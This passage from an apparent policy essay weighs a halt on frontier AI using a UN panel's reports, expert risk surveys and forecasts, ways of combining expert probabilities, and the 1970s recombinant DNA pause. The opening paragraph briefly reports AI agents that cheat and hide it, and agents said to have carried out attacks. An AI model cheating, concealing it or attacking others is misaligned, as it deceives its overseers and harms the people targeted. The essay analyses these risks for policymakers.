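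The case for a halt depends heavily on whether the fault lies in the network or in the training method. A company can repair its network in weeks without stopping other work. If the training method produces agents that cheat and hide it, better networks only contain the problem. Researchers could test whether training is responsible by giving similar agents different rewards and counting how often each group cheats. According to the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents' capability makes the problem worse, because a system that plans better can also become better at pursuing a bad objective. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

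Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel may not recommend a halt, because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel couldn't say whether a halt should cover an army's models. It could still make conditional statements, as the IPCC does. In 2018 the IPCC calculated that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030, but it didn't tell governments to adopt that limit. A scientific panel on AI could similarly report that inspectors have no known way to confirm that a certain kind of model is safe, and leave governments to decide what to do.

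The UN Secretary-General and the panel's co-chairs have gone further than its reports. António Guterres launched the July report by telling governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). The co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, said in a joint message that they were deeply concerned about the race for competitive advantage, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Bengio also said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). That is true, but it isn't an estimate of the danger, since science can't guarantee the safety of most new technologies either. Officials should distinguish these remarks from what all 40 members signed.

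A government also should not count the two reports as separate confirmations of the same findings. Bengio leads both. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma.

Independent scientists can stray outside their expertise as easily as company heads can. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Tribe (2026) asked Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, whether a global agreement to slow AI was achievable. Lensen said he would love to see one but found it hard to imagine in the current geopolitical climate. He may be right. His knowledge of AI is a reason to ask him about the danger, but it gives him no special knowledge of what the US and Chinese governments would sign.

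### How far the experts disagree

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In late 2023 they asked 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16%. Another group of respondents was asked how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so either the wording alone changed the answers or the respondents had given the matter little thought.

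More thought doesn't seem to bring agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, had specialists debate for months with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants could win money for persuasive arguments. Karger and colleagues report in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that few people in either group changed their forecasts much. The AI specialists ended with a median forecast of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the superforecasters with 0.38%.

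Experts disagree about timing too. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel of AI experts when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens by 2100. In July the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. Part of the gap is because Metaculus uses a different definition, which is less demanding in some respects.

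The experts' record suggests that the later dates are too late. When the institute checked answers from the 2022 tournament, it found that specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

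This affects the timing of a halt. If an official plans to act two years before the median expert expects dangerous AI, and that forecast is three years too late, the halt begins a year after the danger does. But being wrong about mathematics doesn't prove that the experts have underestimated the danger, since they could still be right that people will keep control.

Faster progress might not bring the experts together either. The UN panel describes a large 2026 exercise in which economists, AI researchers and others forecast AI's effect on American productivity. Almost all the disagreement remained even when forecasters had to assume the same rate of AI progress, because they disagreed about how the labour market would absorb it. Scientists may likewise accept all the same test results but disagree about the danger, because they expect society to respond very differently.

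### Who should decide how much danger is too much?

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts who should set thresholds, the points at which a developer must take extra precautions or stop. They ran the survey in autumn 2024 with researchers from the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

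| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies should set them for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The idea that companies alone should set the thresholds got the lowest rating of all 98. The experts weren't keen on governments setting them alone either, and generally wanted several groups involved. About a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, so this wasn't simply outsiders criticising companies.

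Respondents were more divided about stopping. The question of whether a developer should pause when a model passes a capability threshold produced the second-widest spread of opinion, and 22% neither agreed nor disagreed. Private-sector respondents were also much less keen than others on telling an independent public body about a breach (0.5 against 1.33). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are a good idea, and 213 of the 379 people they invited didn't take part. Respondents also answered before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone, so some may have since changed their minds about pausing.

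### Combining experts who disagree

When an official needs one figure from several experts, structured elicitation reduces the risk that the most famous or most stubborn person decides it, as might happen if the group met to reach a consensus. The organisers define the event precisely, for instance "AI causes at least a million deaths by the end of 2036". Each expert estimates its chance alone and writes down the reasons. The experts then see one another's answers without names, discuss the differences and answer again in private.

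This clears up misunderstandings but often leaves real disagreement. Suppose three experts finish with estimates of 1%, 5% and 30%, and the government has decided to stop at 10%. It would stop if it used the average, 12%, but continue if it used the median, 5%.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 99, 5 to 95 and 30 to 70, or 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. Their product is 0.000228, and the cube root of that is 0.061. This converts to a probability of about 6%, so the government continues. The three experts' answers are the same under every rule, so the decision depends on which rule the government uses to combine them.

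Each rule also gives an expert with an agenda a different opportunity:

| Rule | Original answers | If the most worried expert says 90% | If the least worried expert says 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 12% | 32% | 12% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 6% | 14% | 1.3% |

A campaigner for a halt can raise the arithmetic mean of risk estimates by exaggerating, while a developer's ally can hardly lower it. With the geometric mean, one of three experts who is extremely confident of safety can nearly cancel out the other two. The median is less vulnerable to both problems, but a lone expert who was right would also have little effect on it.

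The average makes most sense if the experts hold rival theories and the government can't tell which is correct. If each theory has a one-in-three chance of being right, the chance of disaster is 12%. The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts agree on how AI works but have each seen different evidence. Disagreement about AI looks more like the first case, which favours the average, but exaggerated estimates can distort the average, a serious problem when some experts have a stake in the result. The government should choose the rule before it sees the experts' answers, or it will be tempted to pick the one that gives the result it wants. All three rules would lead to the same decision if the government's threshold for stopping were 5% or 20%.

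Treating the experts equally may be a mistake, since some are better judges than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight them by accuracy, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts first answer questions in their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question they give a low, a middle and a high estimate, choosing the low and high ones so that they see a 5% chance of the truth being below the range and a 5% chance of it being above. If an expert judges these chances well, the truth should fall outside the range on about two of every 20 questions.

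The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with a score below a cut-off, often 5%, gets no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, but suppose that the three experts' ranges are about equally narrow:

| Expert's estimate of disaster | Truth fell outside the range | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 of 20 times | 1.00 | 64% |
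| 5% | 4 of 20 times | 0.57 | 36% |
| 30% | 8 of 20 times | 0.006 | None |

The weighted estimate is 2.5%, well below the government's limit. If the expert who said 1% had been the overconfident one and the expert who said 30% had scored 1.00, the estimate would have been 21%.

After a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995, Willy Aspinall used Cooke's method to combine volcanologists' estimates for the officials deciding which areas to evacuate. Volcanologists can practise on past eruptions, but AI experts can practise only on questions such as next year's test scores, and skill at those may not carry over to predicting a catastrophe. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked its 2022 tournament, it found no clear link between how accurate participants had been about the near future and how much danger they saw in the long run. Cooke's method could therefore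 identify whom to trust on how fast AI will improve, but it would be a weak guide to whom to trust on extinction.

### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–1977

Biologists once stopped their own research because of a danger that nobody could measure. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

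In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would use DNA from viruses that infect animals. The scientists had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

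About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the research. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and journalists. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now argued against restrictions. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into detailed guidelines, which bound only the researchers it funded.

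The biologists deserve credit for stopping without being ordered to, but they also decided what the debate would cover. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so the meeting was about how to do the research safely, not whether to do it. Some of the biologists had a growing financial stake in the research. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on a method invented by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

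Outsiders took up the question that summer, when Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed it, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. The city council suspended the riskier work, and the city appointed a board of residents to advise on it. The members, none of whom did recombinant DNA research, included a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

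The board spent about 100 hours on the question, visited laboratories and had scientists from each side debate in front of it. Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher who served on the board, describes the process in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards such as a city committee to oversee it. The council made these recommendations law in February. Unlike the federal guidelines, the city's rules also applied to private companies.

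No known epidemic or serious accident has come from recombinant DNA, and the federal government relaxed its rules within a few years. The biologists who paused the research had probably overestimated the danger, although weakened bacteria and careful handling may have helped prevent accidents. So researchers don't always play down the risks of their own field. Caution was easier for these biologists because they lost only a few months of work and expected to resume. Anthropic or OpenAI would lose far more from a two-year halt.

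The residents of Cambridge could follow an argument between experts, notice when a scientist avoided a question, and decide how much risk their neighbours should bear, even though they couldn't have worked out by themselves whether a weakened bacterium would survive in a sewer. Their task was manageable because it concerned one kind of laboratory in one city, the work stopped for seven months, and experts on both sides could examine the same bacteria. Citizens judging a halt on frontier AI would face a much larger question, and the scientists opposing a developer might never have seen its unreleased model.
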